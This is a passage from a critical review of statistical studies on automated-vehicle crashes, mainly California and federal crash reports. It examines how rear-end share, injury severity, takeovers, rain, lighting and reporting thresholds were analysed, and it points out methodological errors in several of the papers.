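A Bayesian analysis can handle small samples if its priors contain information. The priors that Ren and colleagues use contain almost none, although small samples were one of their reasons for choosing the method. If the 1,000 in their normal prior is a variance, odds ratios as high as about 10²⁷ are plausible under that prior. Gosho and colleagues class a normal prior with a large variance as non-informative. In their simulations, which included samples of 100 with an average of 20 events, only other kinds of prior reduced bias.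 One of these, the log F(2, 2) prior, puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/39 and 39. That range is still very wide for the effect of a bike lane, but it rules out the absurd values that sparse data can produce. Ren and colleagues could have used this prior in the San Francisco models, or priors based on what earlier studies of ordinary crashes had found about night and rain.

With better priors and correct standard errors, the models would have given wider intervals that better reflected the uncertainty. The data would still have included just three rain crashes per mode and 36 crashes whose mode was disputed. No prior can adjust for speed or traffic, because nobody recorded them.

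Ren and colleagues concede part of this, noting that the crash reports lack data on traffic flow, vehicle movements before the crash and the driver, and that a larger sample of crashes would make the findings more general. They also warn that the cars may have driven more cautiously during testing than they would later. With more data, they would like to divide severity into finer grades and study how company-level and crash-level factors combine. They do not discuss the takeovers or the difference in lighting as limitations, or mention that the differences between driving modes went untested.

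## Other crash-report studies that compare the modes

Researchers had analysed California's crash forms before Ren and colleagues did, and others have since used larger samples and added federal reports on Level 2 cars. Those who compared the two modes by crash type found more rear-end crashes in automated mode, but they disagree about whether the mode changes severity. Hardly anyone tested whether a condition such as rain or darkness matters more in one mode than in the other, which people would need to know to make decisions about handing over control.

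### Rear-end crashes

The first 26 reports already showed this pattern. In the crash table that Favarò and colleagues compiled, 11 of the 16 cars in automated mode had damage to the rear bumper or hatch, compared with two of the ten cars that a person was driving, either throughout or after a disengagement.

Favarò and colleagues did not fit a regression. They reported that 62% of crashes were rear-end, about twice the 30% that NHTSA estimates for ordinary vehicles. They attribute the difference to the technology preventing most other kinds of crash, which leaves mainly rear-end ones. This is possible, but other drivers may also hit automated cars from behind more often per mile, and crash forms alone can't separate the two explanations.

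Xu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical analysis of the patterns and characteristics of connected and autonomous vehicle involved crashes*, fitted logistic regressions to 72 crashes from January 2015 to June 2018. Because the sample was small, they estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the model to many samples drawn at random, with repeats, from the crashes and measures how much the results vary. They found that rear-end crashes were more likely in automated mode and when the test car was turning.

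Boggs, Wali and Khattak (2020), in *Exploratory analysis of automated vehicle crashes in California*, applied a hierarchical Bayesian model to 124 crashes from October 2014 to November 2018. They also found that rear-end crashes were more likely in automated mode and in areas of mixed land use. Overall, 61% of the crashes were rear-end. Wang and Li (2019), in *Exploring the mechanism of crashes with automated vehicles using statistical modeling approaches*, found the same percentage of rear-end crashes in a set of 113. In their data, the test car ran into the vehicle ahead more often when a person was driving it.

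*Descriptive analysis of reports on autonomous vehicle collisions in California* (Pokorny and Høye, 2022) has the clearest numbers. Of the 208 crashes it covers from January 2021 to June 2022, 93 happened in automated mode, 86 in manual mode and 29 right after a disengagement. The odds that a crash was rear-end were 4.7 times as high in automated mode as in the other two categories combined (95% interval 2.6 to 8.5). The paper's percentages correspond to 61 rear-end crashes out of 93 in automated mode and 33 out of 115 in the other two categories.

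Ren and colleagues' raw counts gave an odds ratio of only 2.1, but they counted crashes after a disengagement as automated. According to Pokorny and Høye, such crashes are typically sideswipes and angle crashes in which the driver had taken over to handle a critical situation. If none of the 29 crashes after a disengagement was a rear-end crash, counting them as automated would reduce the odds ratio from 4.7 to 1.6. If five were, it would be 2.4. The different definitions of automated mode could therefore explain the whole gap between the two studies' odds ratios.

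Test drivers may switch the system off for tight manoeuvres, which would explain some of the difference between the modes. Pokorny and Høye judged the test car to be at fault in nine sideswipes, and in six of these a person was driving and hit a parked vehicle. Of the crashes involving only the test car, 57% also happened in manual mode. Such crashes lower the share of rear-end crashes in manual mode, even if following drivers treat the car the same way in both modes.

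These studies provide fewer independent confirmations than their number suggests. Favarò, Xu and Boggs and their colleagues all used the same California file, which held only 107 reports by late October 2018. Wang and Li took all but six of their crashes from it too. Ren and colleagues used San Francisco crashes from May 2018 to March 2021, which overlap slightly with those early reports and by three months with Pokorny and Høye's data. The rear-end result has therefore appeared in three nearly separate sets of crashes, all from California's reporting system.

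### Injuries in the California reports

Of the 606 crashes that companies had reported on the California forms by September 2023, only 15.4% hurt someone. In the data that Boggs and colleagues used, the share was 13%, or about 16 crashes, which is very few for a model with several factors.

Pokorny and Høye found no substantial difference in severity between the modes. Of their 24 injury crashes, 22 involved only minor injuries. According to their breakdown, between 9 and 13 of the 24 happened in automated mode. Injury crashes therefore made up 10% to 14% of crashes in automated mode, compared with 10% to 13% of the rest.

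Crashes with cyclists and other vulnerable road users may be an exception. Of the nine that happened in manual mode, one caused an injury, compared with seven of the 11 that happened in automated mode or right after a disengagement. Chance alone would be somewhat unlikely to produce a difference this large, but the difference is one of many that a reader could pick out of the data, and it is based on only eight injury crashes.

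It is also unclear what the system contributed, because the driver had already taken over in seven of the 11 crashes. The odds that a crash happened right after a disengagement were four times as high when it involved a vulnerable road user. Drivers take over because they see a cyclist in trouble, and some of those situations end in a crash whoever is driving, so the higher odds don't mean that taking over is dangerous.

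### Crashes collected from the news

Wang and Li, by contrast, concluded that automated driving brings more severe injuries. They studied 113 crashes, 76 in automated mode and 37 in manual mode. The California forms supplied 107 of these. The other six came from news reports, which they checked against the findings of federal crash investigators.

The six added crashes determine the result. Three of the 113 crashes were fatal and one caused a serious injury, all in automated mode by Wang and Li's definition. Three of these four were in Florida, California and Utah and involved Teslas using Autopilot, which is only a Level 2 system. In the fourth, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. None of the four belongs on California's test forms, so they must be among the six.

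News reports are also a poor way to fill gaps in this kind of sample. A death in a car that was steering itself makes national news, but a death in the same model with the system off usually doesn't. Adding crashes from the news could therefore easily have made automated mode look worse, but probably not manual mode.

For each mode, Wang and Li fitted an ordinal logistic regression, which treats the five KABCO grades as ordered steps. The only explanatory factor was whether the test car was at fault. In manual mode, the coefficient for "not at fault" was −18.556 with a standard error of zero. This is a sign of separation, which happens when a factor splits the outcomes perfectly. The fit then keeps improving as the coefficient moves towards minus infinity, and the software stops at an arbitrary large negative number. The standard error of zero is meaningless because the true uncertainty is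 enormous.

The counts behind this can be worked out from the other printed coefficients and their standard errors, which match 28 manual crashes in which the test car was not at fault, five of them with injuries. In the remaining nine manual crashes the test car was at fault, and none had injuries. If fault had nothing to do with injury, all five injury crashes would still fall among the 28 about 23% of the time. Wang and Li nevertheless describe a significant increase in severity when someone else was at fault. Their table also gives −18.556 as an odds ratio, although an odds ratio can't be negative.

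In automated mode, the reported odds of a milder outcome were 57 times as high when the test car was not at fault as when it was, with an interval of 8 to 404. The test car was at fault in 15 crashes, only six of them in automated mode, and four of those six were the fatal and serious crashes from the news. As a result, the fitted model predicts a 42% chance of a death in any crash where an automated car is at fault.

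Without the models, the modes barely differ. The same reconstruction gives 11 injury crashes out of 76 in automated mode and five out of 37 in manual mode, or about 14% in each. Removing the four severe crashes taken from news reports leaves seven out of 72 in automated mode, about 10%. The reconstruction also implies one more "possible injury" than Wang and Li's table contains, so one of the figures is slightly off.

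Wang and Li also built a classification tree, which splits the crashes into groups with similar outcomes. It graded the severity of 91% of the crashes correctly, but predicting "no injury" every time would have been right for 86%. The tree did better because it recognised all four fatal and serious crashes and two of the ten in the next most severe grade. They tested it on the same crashes they had used to build it, so its success with those four famous crashes is weak evidence that it would grade new ones correctly.

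Török (2022), in *Do Automated Vehicles Reduce the Risk of Crashes*, used public reports for all 40 crashes in his sample, which happened worldwide between 2016 and 2021. Teslas were involved in 70% of the crashes, and the automated system was on in 38%. He scored the severity of each crash by counting 100 for each death, 10 for each serious injury and 1 for each slight injury. He compared the scores for automated and manual driving with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores, so a few extreme values have little effect on the result.

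On straight roads, crashes with the system off were more severe, but only at the 10% significance level. On flat terrain, in daytime and at 80 to 100 km/h, they were also more severe, but only at the 20% level. Török looked at many conditions and found no difference that was significant at the usual 5% level. If the modes didn't differ at all, about one comparison in ten would still be significant at the 10% level.

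News coverage may also have biased this sample in the opposite direction from Wang and Li's. A minor crash is newsworthy if Autopilot was on, but a crash with a person driving probably has to be severe to make the news. That alone could make manual crashes look worse. Török's average scores were higher with the system on at night and in mountains, so the direction of the difference between modes depends on the condition. He compares modes within each condition, which is closer to the right question than most studies get, but 40 crashes are too few to answer it.

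### Driver assistance and automated systems

Since 2021, researchers have been able to use federal crash reports to compare Level 2 driver assistance with automated driving systems. The two kinds of system are in different vehicles on different roads, so this can't replace a comparison between two modes of the same car.

Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation*, collected 1,001 Level 2 crashes from the federal reports and 548 crashes of Level 4 cars from California's forms. Of the Level 2 crashes, 67% happened on highways, compared with 2% of the Level 4 crashes. The car was travelling at 20 miles an hour or less in 80% of the Level 4 crashes and 13% of the Level 2 crashes, so any difference in severity could easily come from speed.

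Ding and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, with three outcomes: no injury, minor injury, and moderate or worse injury. Neither model includes driving mode, even though a person was driving in many of the California crashes. The injury data are also doubtful. Their table shows that about 186 of the 548 California crashes (34%) caused an injury, but the 606 reports filed by September 2023 contain only about 93 injury crashes. Ding and colleagues used vehicle damage as well as the written descriptions to assign injuries, which may explain their higher count.

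A different problem with the Level 2 data is that most of the 1,001 crashes appear to meet none of the federal reporting criteria. Companies had to report a crash only if it met at least one, and at the time these included a vehicle being towed away, for Level 2 cars as well. Air bags went off in only 8% of the crashes, tow trucks removed a vehicle in 8%, and 11% caused an injury. Even if none of these overlapped, they would cover little more than a quarter of the crashes, and adding the few that involved pedestrians or motorcycles would not change this much. Blank fields may have become "no" during processing.

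The published statistics also don't support treating Level 2 and Level 4 separately. Two separate models must fit at least as well as one shared model with the same factors, but according to the published log-likelihoods, the shared model fits better (−322.94, compared with −381.98 for the two separate models together). These values give a test statistic of −118.08, which is impossible, but the table reports it as +118.08. There may still be good reasons to separate the two levels.

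*A Comparison of Patterns and Contributing Factors of ADAS and ADS involved Crashes* makes better use of the written descriptions. Yan, Huang and He turned each description into a sequence of events, such as "drives ahead, malfunctions, hits an object". An algorithm then aligned every pair of sequences, adding penalties for gaps and mismatches, and the researchers grouped similar sequences into five patterns.

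The results fit the California pattern. In 57 of 110 crashes of automated driving systems, the car had stopped before the other party hit it, compared with 9 of 92 Level 2 crashes. Level 2 cars more often hit an object (20 crashes, compared with 10). The descriptions of ten Level 2 crashes mentioned a distracted driver or a driver's mistake, while none of the automated-system descriptions did. These differences suggest that the two technologies fail in different ways, although there is less reason to mention a driver when describing a robotaxi crash.

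Yan and colleagues started with 1,374 Level 2 reports and discarded 93% of them as duplicates, confidential or too vague. Every field was filled in for only four of the remaining 92 reports and for 44 of the 110 on automated systems. An algorithm estimated the missing values, and the regressions treated those estimates as observations, which makes the uncertainty intervals too narrow. The injury model also omits the level of automation, so the study didn't test whether it affects injuries. The researchers left it out because they had found that it predicted the crash pattern and they wanted to avoid using two overlapping factors.

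Fu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *New insights into factors affecting the severity of autonomous vehicle crashes*, pooled California and federal crash reports from 2015 to 2022. They used a mixed multinomial logit, a model that estimates each injury grade separately and lets some effects vary from crash to crash. Slight injuries were more likely when driver assistance was engaged and less likely when an automated driving system was engaged. That reduction was smaller in rear-end crashes.

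Fu and colleagues' result is plausible, but pooling the sources makes it hard to interpret. A Level 2 crash usually entered the data only if it was serious, while California companies reported even scuffed bumpers. Automated systems would therefore have a smaller share of injury crashes even if they were no safer. The model includes road type, which helps account for the difference between highways and city streets, but it can't account for the mild Level 2 crashes that nobody reported. A lower chance of slight injury could also mean either more uninjured people or more severely injured ones.

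Only Pan and Yang (2026), in *Analysis of correlation between self-driving car takeover mode and accident severity*, make control at the time of the crash their main subject. They took 392 crashes from AVOID, the public dataset that Ding and colleagues' group assembled. An automated system was driving in 194 of them, driver assistance was in use in 86, and a person had taken over in 112. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once, so that daylight, for example, can affect severity both directly and through who was driving.

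The coefficient linking takeover mode to severity is −0.153 (p = 0.046). Its meaning depends on how the three categories were numbered, which the published tables don't show. If the numbers rise from automated system to human takeover, crashes after a takeover were milder, but if the order is reversed, they were more severe. Using a single coefficient for all three categories also assumes that driver assistance lies exactly midway between the other two.

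Pan and Yang's model also fits poorly. One standard index of fit is 0.592, and they say it should exceed 0.9. Their two tables give conflicting estimates for rain. The coefficient between rain and takeover mode is −4.384 and highly significant in one table, but 0.006 with a p-value of 0.869 in the other. Only 14 of the crashes happened in rain. Basing a rule about takeovers on these results would be unwise.

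### Where the studies agree and clash

The table lists the main results, including those of Ren and colleagues. Apart from the first two rows, most results concern severity in one mode or in both modes combined, so they don't show how the modes differ.

| Question | Main findings | Conflicting or unclear findings |
|---|---|---|
| Are rear-end crashes a larger share in automated mode? | Yes: Favarò and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Boggs and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, Pokorny and Høye | None in the opposite direction |
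| Does the mode change severity? | No clear difference: Pokorny and Høye; raw counts of Ren and colleagues | Automated worse: Wang and Li. Manual worse on straight roads: Török. Fewer slight injuries with automated systems: Fu and colleagues. Direction unclear: Pan and Yang |
| Are crashes worse at night? | Yes: Ren and colleagues (automated mode only), Fu and colleagues | No, milder: Yan and colleagues |
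| Are crashes worse in rain or on wet roads? | Yes: Boggs and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (automated mode only), Fu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, Ding and colleagues | Inconsistent tables: Pan and Yang |
| Are crashes worse at intersections? | Yes: Boggs and colleagues | No, milder: Pan and Yang. Varies from crash to crash: Ding and colleagues |

Several of the conflicting findings probably come from different definitions. Yan and colleagues count 5 p.m. to 6 a.m. as night, which includes the evening rush hour and, in summer, hours of daylight. They found the odds of injury at night to be about a third of those during the day. According to Pokorny and Høye's summary, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked at lighting rather than time of day in 133 California crashes and found more injuries in poor light.

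The estimated effect of intersections depends most on what they are compared with. Nearly a quarter of the crashes in Pan and Yang's sample happened on highways, where speeds are high, so intersections look mild by comparison. In a sample of city driving, intersections are compared with ordinary streets and can look worse because of crossing traffic. In Ding and colleagues' model for Level 4 cars, the effect of an intersection on moderate or worse injuries varies widely. It makes such injuries more likely in about 29% of crashes, but in about 81% when the sky is cloudy. It's hard to see why clouds would change the effect of an intersection, and only 9% of the crashes happened under cloudy skies.

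The studies mostly agree on the direction of rain's effect but differ widely on its size. Ren and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.09 for rain in automated crashes. Yan and colleagues report 12.6 for wet roads, with an interval from 4.3 to 36.5. In Ding and colleagues' Level 2 model, the coefficient for a road that isn't dry implies that the odds of a moderate or worse injury, relative to no injury, are about 470 times higher. A real effect of wet roads would not vary this much between samples. The variation more likely comes from sparse data, different reporting thresholds and processing errors.

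The companies behind the reports have changed too. Google filed 22 of the first 26, and Cruise dominated Ren and colleagues' sample. Of the 970 reports to March 2026 that Alam and colleagues analysed, Waymo filed 424, Cruise 239 and Zoox 142. "Automated mode" therefore refers to different software in different cities from one study to the next, and a change in its apparent effect may be due to the change in companies.

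Studies can extract different data from the same forms. Das, Dutta and Tsapakis (2020), also in Pokorny and Høye's summary, concluded that the written descriptions were not enough to determine the driving mode. Pokorny and Høye had found 20 crashes with vulnerable road users in 208 reports, but Alam and colleagues, using a language model, found 14 with cyclists and three with pedestrians among all 970. In 71% of the reports, the extracted information about the vehicles' movements was inconsistent, either because the form had conflicting entries or because the software misread it. The test car's speed was missing from 76% of the reports and the other party's from 88%, so no regression on these forms can properly adjust for speed.

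Some researchers have tried to make up for the small number of injury crashes with SMOTE, which creates artificial injury crashes by blending real ones. This can stop an algorithm from predicting "no injury" every time. But the artificial crashes add no new information about what happens in rain or after a disengagement, and treating them as real would make the results look more certain than they are.

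A single regression on all the California reports, with terms to test whether each factor's effect differs between modes, would be more useful than another set of separate models. It would still detect only large differences. Suppose that half of the 970 crashes had happened in each mode, that 15% had caused an injury, and that the factor of interest was present in half. The factor's odds ratio in one mode would then have to be about twice that in the other for the difference to be significant. Rain is present in far fewer crashes, so its odds ratios would have to differ by more.

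## Automated cars matched with ordinary human-driven cars

Ordinary drivers provide far more crashes for comparison than test drivers in manual mode. California recorded 187,211 fatal and injury crashes in 2019, so for each crash of an automated car, a researcher can usually find several crashes of human-driven cars on similar streets at a similar hour. Matching crashes this way removes some of the differences between where robotaxis and other cars drive, but not the difference in reporting thresholds.

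### Matching each crash with five others

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched 548 California crashes of Level 4 cars with crashes of human-driven cars at the same location. If an intersection or city street had too few, they used similar places within five miles, and for a highway crash they stayed on the same highway. They also matched the road type, day of the week and time of day. They added human-driven crashes to each group until the estimates stopped changing much, which took five per automated-car crash, or 2,740 in all.

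They then fitted a conditional logistic regression, which estimates how well the recorded factors pick out the automated car's crash from the six in its group. The probability of picking the right one is

P = exp(b·x₀) / [exp(b·x₀) + exp(b·x₁) + … + exp(b·x₅)],

where x₀ lists the factors present in the automated car's crash, x₁ to x₅ do the same for the five human crashes, and b holds the coefficients. The software chooses the b that makes the product of these probabilities over all 548 groups as large as possible, and the coefficients give odds ratios in the usual way. Anything that all six crashes share cancels out of the fraction. A dangerous corner therefore can't bias the result, and a group in which it rained during all six crashes, or none, adds nothing to the estimate for rain.

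The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk and 1.99 for turning, but well below 1 for rain, rear-end crashes and deaths. Abdel-Aty and Ding concluded that automated cars are generally less likely to crash than human-driven ones, except at dawn or dusk and when turning. Scimex's *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly*, a press release from the journal's publisher, also reported fewer accidents in most scenarios.

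### Crashes compared with crashes

The study can't support that conclusion, because its cases and controls have both crashed. In an ordinary case-control study, the cases have a disease and the controls don't, so if smoking is more common among the cases, it probably raises the risk. This study is more like a comparison of lung cancer patients with heart patients, which could show which group contained more smokers but not how much smoking raised the risk of either disease.

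Suppose a human-driven fleet and an automated fleet each drive 100 million miles by day and 20 million at dusk, with these invented crash rates per million miles.

| Light | Human rate | Human crashes | Automated rate | Automated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4 | 400 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Dusk | 5 | 100 | 1.25 | 25 |

The automated cars crash an eighth as often as the human drivers by day and a quarter as often at dusk. But a researcher with only the crash data would calculate an odds ratio for dusk of (25/50) / (100/400) = 2, and might wrongly report that automated cars are twice as likely to crash at dusk.

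What the crash-only ratio measures is

(rate ratio at dusk / rate ratio by day) × (automated dusk-to-day miles / human dusk-to-day miles),

where a rate ratio is the automated crash rate divided by the human one. The first part is an interaction, like the mode difference, and it is worth knowing because it shows when the system's advantage shrinks. It doesn't show whether there is an advantage, which is what matters for handing over control. In the example, the system should keep driving at dusk. The second part is exposure. If the automated fleet drove 40 million miles at dusk instead of 20 million, the odds ratio would be 4, although the cars drove no worse.

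Inverting one of the ratios also shows that they aren't risks. An odds ratio of 0.335 for rain is the same result as an odds ratio of 3.0 for the absence of rain. If the first were evidence that automated cars are safer in the rain, the second would be evidence that they are three times as dangerous in dry weather. Whether automated cars appear safer "in most scenarios" then depends on the choice of which scenarios to list.

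Abdel-Aty and Ding partly recognise this in their methods, where they write that they wanted to compare the characteristics of crashes and that a direct comparison isn't viable because the two groups' exposure is so unequal. Their supplement does give mileage, but those figures suggest the opposite. Automated test cars had 67 crashes in 2.64 million miles in 2019, or about 25 per million. The human rate for that year works out at 0.53 per million miles, although a misplaced decimal point makes it 0.05 in their table. At face value, the automated cars crashed nearly 50 times as often. That comparison isn't fair either, because the human count includes only crashes that injured or killed someone, while the automated count includes almost any contact.

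The same gap in the records lowers the odds ratio for deaths, regardless of how well the automated cars drive.

### The ratios before and after matching

There is reason to doubt the ratios themselves, apart from how they should be interpreted. Readers can easily calculate a raw odds ratio for each factor from the supplement, which gives the share of crashes with that factor before matching.

| Factor | Automated cars (548) | All human crashes | Raw odds ratio | Matched odds ratio (95% interval) |
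|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 (2.55–10.79) |
| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 (1.42–2.78) |
| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.34 (0.20–0.58) |
| Rear-end | 48.2% | 45.3% | 1.12 | 0.46 (0.32–0.66) |
| Entering a traffic lane | 9.0% | 3.0% | 3.18 | 0.27 (0.21–0.34) |
| Running off the road | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.07 | 0.02 (0.01–0.05) |
| Fatal | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.20 | 0.10 (0.06–0.16) |

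Before matching, dawn and dusk were less common among the automated cars' crashes than among the human-driven cars' crashes. The same was true of the wider set of 2,100 crashes that includes driver assistance, where the share was 3.5%. Matching can legitimately reverse an association, but this reversal is hard to explain. Only about 14 of the 548 automated cars' crashes happened at dawn or dusk. Leaving the other factors aside, an odds ratio of 5.25 would mean that about 14 of the 2,740 matched human crashes, or 0.5%, did too. Yet Abdel-Aty and Ding matched on time of day, which should have made the two groups' light conditions more alike. Within a group of six crashes at the same hour, the light can differ only because of the season or because the matching was loose. The study is therefore weak support for their explanation that low sun and shadows interfere with the sensors.

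The same rough calculation, applied to another ratio, implies that nearly half of the matched human crashes began with a car running off the road, compared with 1.7% of all human crashes. Adjusting for other factors could explain some of this difference, but surely not all of it.

Some of the intervals are also impossibly narrow. In this kind of model, the standard error for a factor can't be smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of automated-car crashes in which the factor was present. Only one of the 548 automated-car crashes was fatal, so the standard error for deaths is at least 1, and the interval around 0.10 should run at least from 0.01 to 0.69. But the printed interval corresponds to a standard error of 0.27. The intervals for backing and for entering a lane are too narrow by the same test.

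The factors for vehicle movement have a different problem. The car was stopped before the crash in 16.5% of the automated cars' crashes and 0.16% of the human ones. But 45% of the human crashes were rear-end crashes, in which the car in front is often stationary, so the human records probably describe the driver who ran into something. The automated records always describe the test car, even when another car hit it. This difference would also help explain why drivers were inattentive in 20% of the human crashes and 0.9% of the automated ones. If so, the ratio for turning largely compares human drivers who caused a crash with test cars that someone else hit.

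Abdel-Aty and Ding don't mention removing crashes in which a person was driving the test car, so their "automated" group probably includes both automated and manual driving.

### Struck and striking

In the study's rear-end crashes between a test car and an ordinary one, the test car was hit from behind in 252 and hit the other car in 67. The automated system was driving the test car in 64% of the crashes where it was hit, and a person was driving it in 72% of those where it hit the other car. The following table gives the approximate counts.

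| Mode | Test car struck | Test car striking | Struck per striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 161 | 19 | 8.5 |
| Manual | 91 | 48 | 1.9 |

The odds that the test car was struck, rather than striking, were about 4.5 times as high in automated mode as in manual mode, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 8.1. This difference is large compared with its uncertainty, unlike most of the differences between modes reported so far. Crashes in which the test car was struck were also less often worse than minor (18%) than those in which it was striking (33%).

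Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that the human drivers reacted more slowly, but takeovers could produce the same pattern. A test driver can see a collision coming from ahead and take over, but will seldom see one coming from behind. If the form then records manual mode, striking crashes that began in automated mode are counted as manual, while most crashes in which the car was struck are still counted as automated. If about half of the 48 manual striking crashes had followed a takeover, counting them as automated would remove the difference between the modes.

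### Struck cars as a sample of traffic

When researchers lack mileage for both automated and manual driving, they can estimate exposure from struck cars, a method called induced exposure. It assumes that drivers hit from behind are usually there by chance. Researchers divide a group's share of striking cars by its share of struck cars. In *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions in two-vehicle rear-end and same-direction sideswipe* (2026), for example, this ratio is 1.26 for male drivers in rear-end crashes, which suggests that men run into the car ahead somewhat more often than their presence in traffic would predict.

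For Abdel-Aty and Ding's test cars, the ratio is 0.28 / 0.64 = 0.44 in automated mode and 0.72 / 0.36 = 2.0 in manual mode. Taken literally, these ratios mean that the system ran into the car ahead 0.22 times as often per mile as the human drivers did.

This works only if the two modes are equally likely to be hit from behind over the same distance, and Scanlon and colleagues' point about braking puts that in doubt. If automated cars are hit from behind k times as often per mile as manually driven ones, the system's relative striking rate is 0.22 × k. Most of the advantage remains if k is 2, but none remains if k is 4.5.

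A value that high is conceivable. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, compared California's automated cars with ordinary drivers in a naturalistic study, which records people's everyday driving. Pokorny and Høye report Goodall's result as a struck-from-behind crash rate 4.8 times as high for the automated cars. This number can't stand in for k, because other drivers may also hit test cars more often when a person is driving them. But it shows that the assumption behind induced exposure is doubtful for these cars.

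Takeovers can't distort the counts for driverless cars, which have no driver to take over. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, applied induced exposure to federal reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes with a visible or worse injury, a towed vehicle or a deployed air bag. There was about one striking driverless car for every eight struck (ratio 0.121, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The California test cars had almost the same ratio in automated mode, with 19 striking and 161 struck, so takeovers probably don't explain most of that imbalance. They may still have inflated the number of striking crashes in manual mode.

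Jang compares the figure of 0.121 for driverless cars with a human baseline of exactly 1. The baseline is 1 more or less by definition, because a rear-end crash between two ordinary cars has one striking car and one struck car. The low figure could mean that driverless cars rarely run into others, that others often run into them, or both.

Jang argues that the data show no sign of abrupt braking by driverless cars. In several other crash types, driverless cars were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven cars, but in rear-end crashes they were stationary less often (52%, compared with 65%). This evidence is inconclusive because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

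Findings about who hit whom also depend on which part of a crash report researchers use. Jang had a language model read the companies' written descriptions, and it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The model tended to follow the companies' framing even when instructed to judge by the contact alone, so Jang used the contact points for the main estimate. Studies that rely on the descriptions may well undercount crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle.

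### Crash types on the same streets

Novat, Kidando and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative study of collision types between automated and conventional vehicles*, matched crashes more closely by location. They compared 127 automated-car crashes from 2017 to 2020 with 865 conventional-car crashes that happened within 50 feet of them. They report that automated cars were 43% more likely to be in rear-end crashes, 16% less likely to be in sideswipe or broadside crashes, and 27% less likely to be in other kinds. These figures are probably percentage-point changes in each type's share of crashes, not changes in risk, because they add up to zero, as changes in shares must. A rise in the rear-end share from 20% to 63%, for example, would be 43 points but would more than triple the share.

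Other comparisons also find that rear-end crashes make up a larger share of automated cars' crashes. In Pokorny and Høye's summary of Petrović and colleagues (2020), 64% of automated cars' crashes were rear-end, compared with 28% of conventional cars' crashes. *交叉口自动驾驶车辆事故前场景生成与致因分析*, a Chinese study of intersection crashes based on 470 California reports, puts the share of automated cars hit from behind at 4.03 times the conventional share. The exception is Abdel-Aty and Ding's rear-end ratio of 0.46, which they attribute to sensors that react faster than people do. But in 79% of the rear-end crashes in their data between a test car and an ordinary car, the ordinary car hit the test car.

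In *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid objected that Abdel-Aty and Ding's statistical approach obscures the specific problems behind the crashes. One remedy is to sort crashes by pre-crash scenario, meaning what each vehicle was doing and what made the collision imminent. Liu, Wang and colleagues sorted crashes of both automated and conventional cars this way in *Crash comparison of autonomous and conventional vehicles using pre-crash scenario typology* (2021).

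Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026), in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, coded whole sequences of events. Their data covered 555 crashes of Waymo and Cruise cars in automated mode and 39,270 crashes of human-driven cars in cities in the western United States. Of the crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated car that was slowing down, 25% happened at intersections with stop signs, compared with 0.3% in the corresponding human group. Disengagements were also unusually common in these crashes, and Andriola and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues had similar results.

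The findings on turning are the most informative. Rear-end crashes made up 89% of the automated cars' right-turn crashes and 83% of their left-turn crashes. For human-driven cars, the most common type was an angle crash, at 61% for right turns and 69% for left turns. In a typical automated crash, the car began a right turn, stopped to give way, and the vehicle behind ran into it. In a typical human crash, the turning car collided with a vehicle coming from another direction.

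This helps explain results that seem to conflict. Abdel-Aty and Ding found turning overrepresented among automated cars' crashes. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human-driven cars' crashes, only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. Jang doesn't consider the two results directly comparable because the study designs differ so much. But both could be true if automated cars seldom turn into someone's path and often get hit from behind while hesitating. In that case, handing turns to a person might prevent some rear-end crashes but cause more angle crashes, and it isn't obvious that this would be an improvement.

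Andriola and colleagues also found three patterns that formed no group of their own in the human data:

- another car changes lanes in front of the automated car, which slows down, and a third vehicle hits it,
- both cars have stopped, and the one behind moves off first, and
- the automated car stops for an oncoming vehicle on a narrow street, and that vehicle scrapes it while squeezing past.

These patterns may be peculiar to automated cars. But the last two are low-speed contacts, which are often missing from the human records.

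Andriola and colleagues matched by region, not by street, which limits some of their other comparisons. They found that 68.5% of the automated cars' crashes happened at intersections, compared with 34.9% of the human-driven cars' crashes, and concluded that intersections are harder for automated cars. But a robotaxi in central San Francisco reaches an intersection every block, so a high share of its crashes would happen at intersections even if it drove through them well.

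Crashes appear to be much less severe in automated cars. Andriola and colleagues report that 36% of human drivers' crashes involved an injury, compared with 11.6% of automated cars' crashes in one passage and 14.5% in another. Reporting thresholds account for some of this difference, and so do driverless cars with nobody inside to get hurt. Among the more serious crashes that Jang selected, 66% of the human ones caused an injury, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers and 14% for empty ones. Counting only the driverless cars with passengers narrows the gap from 38 percentage points to 22, so empty cars explain about 42% of it.

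Towing practices may explain some of the rest. In Jang's full set of reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash therefore includes many mild crashes, but only on the automated side. When Jang used that rule, the share of crashes that happened while reversing was more than ten times as high for automated cars as for human-driven ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

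## Crash rates per mile by crash type and condition

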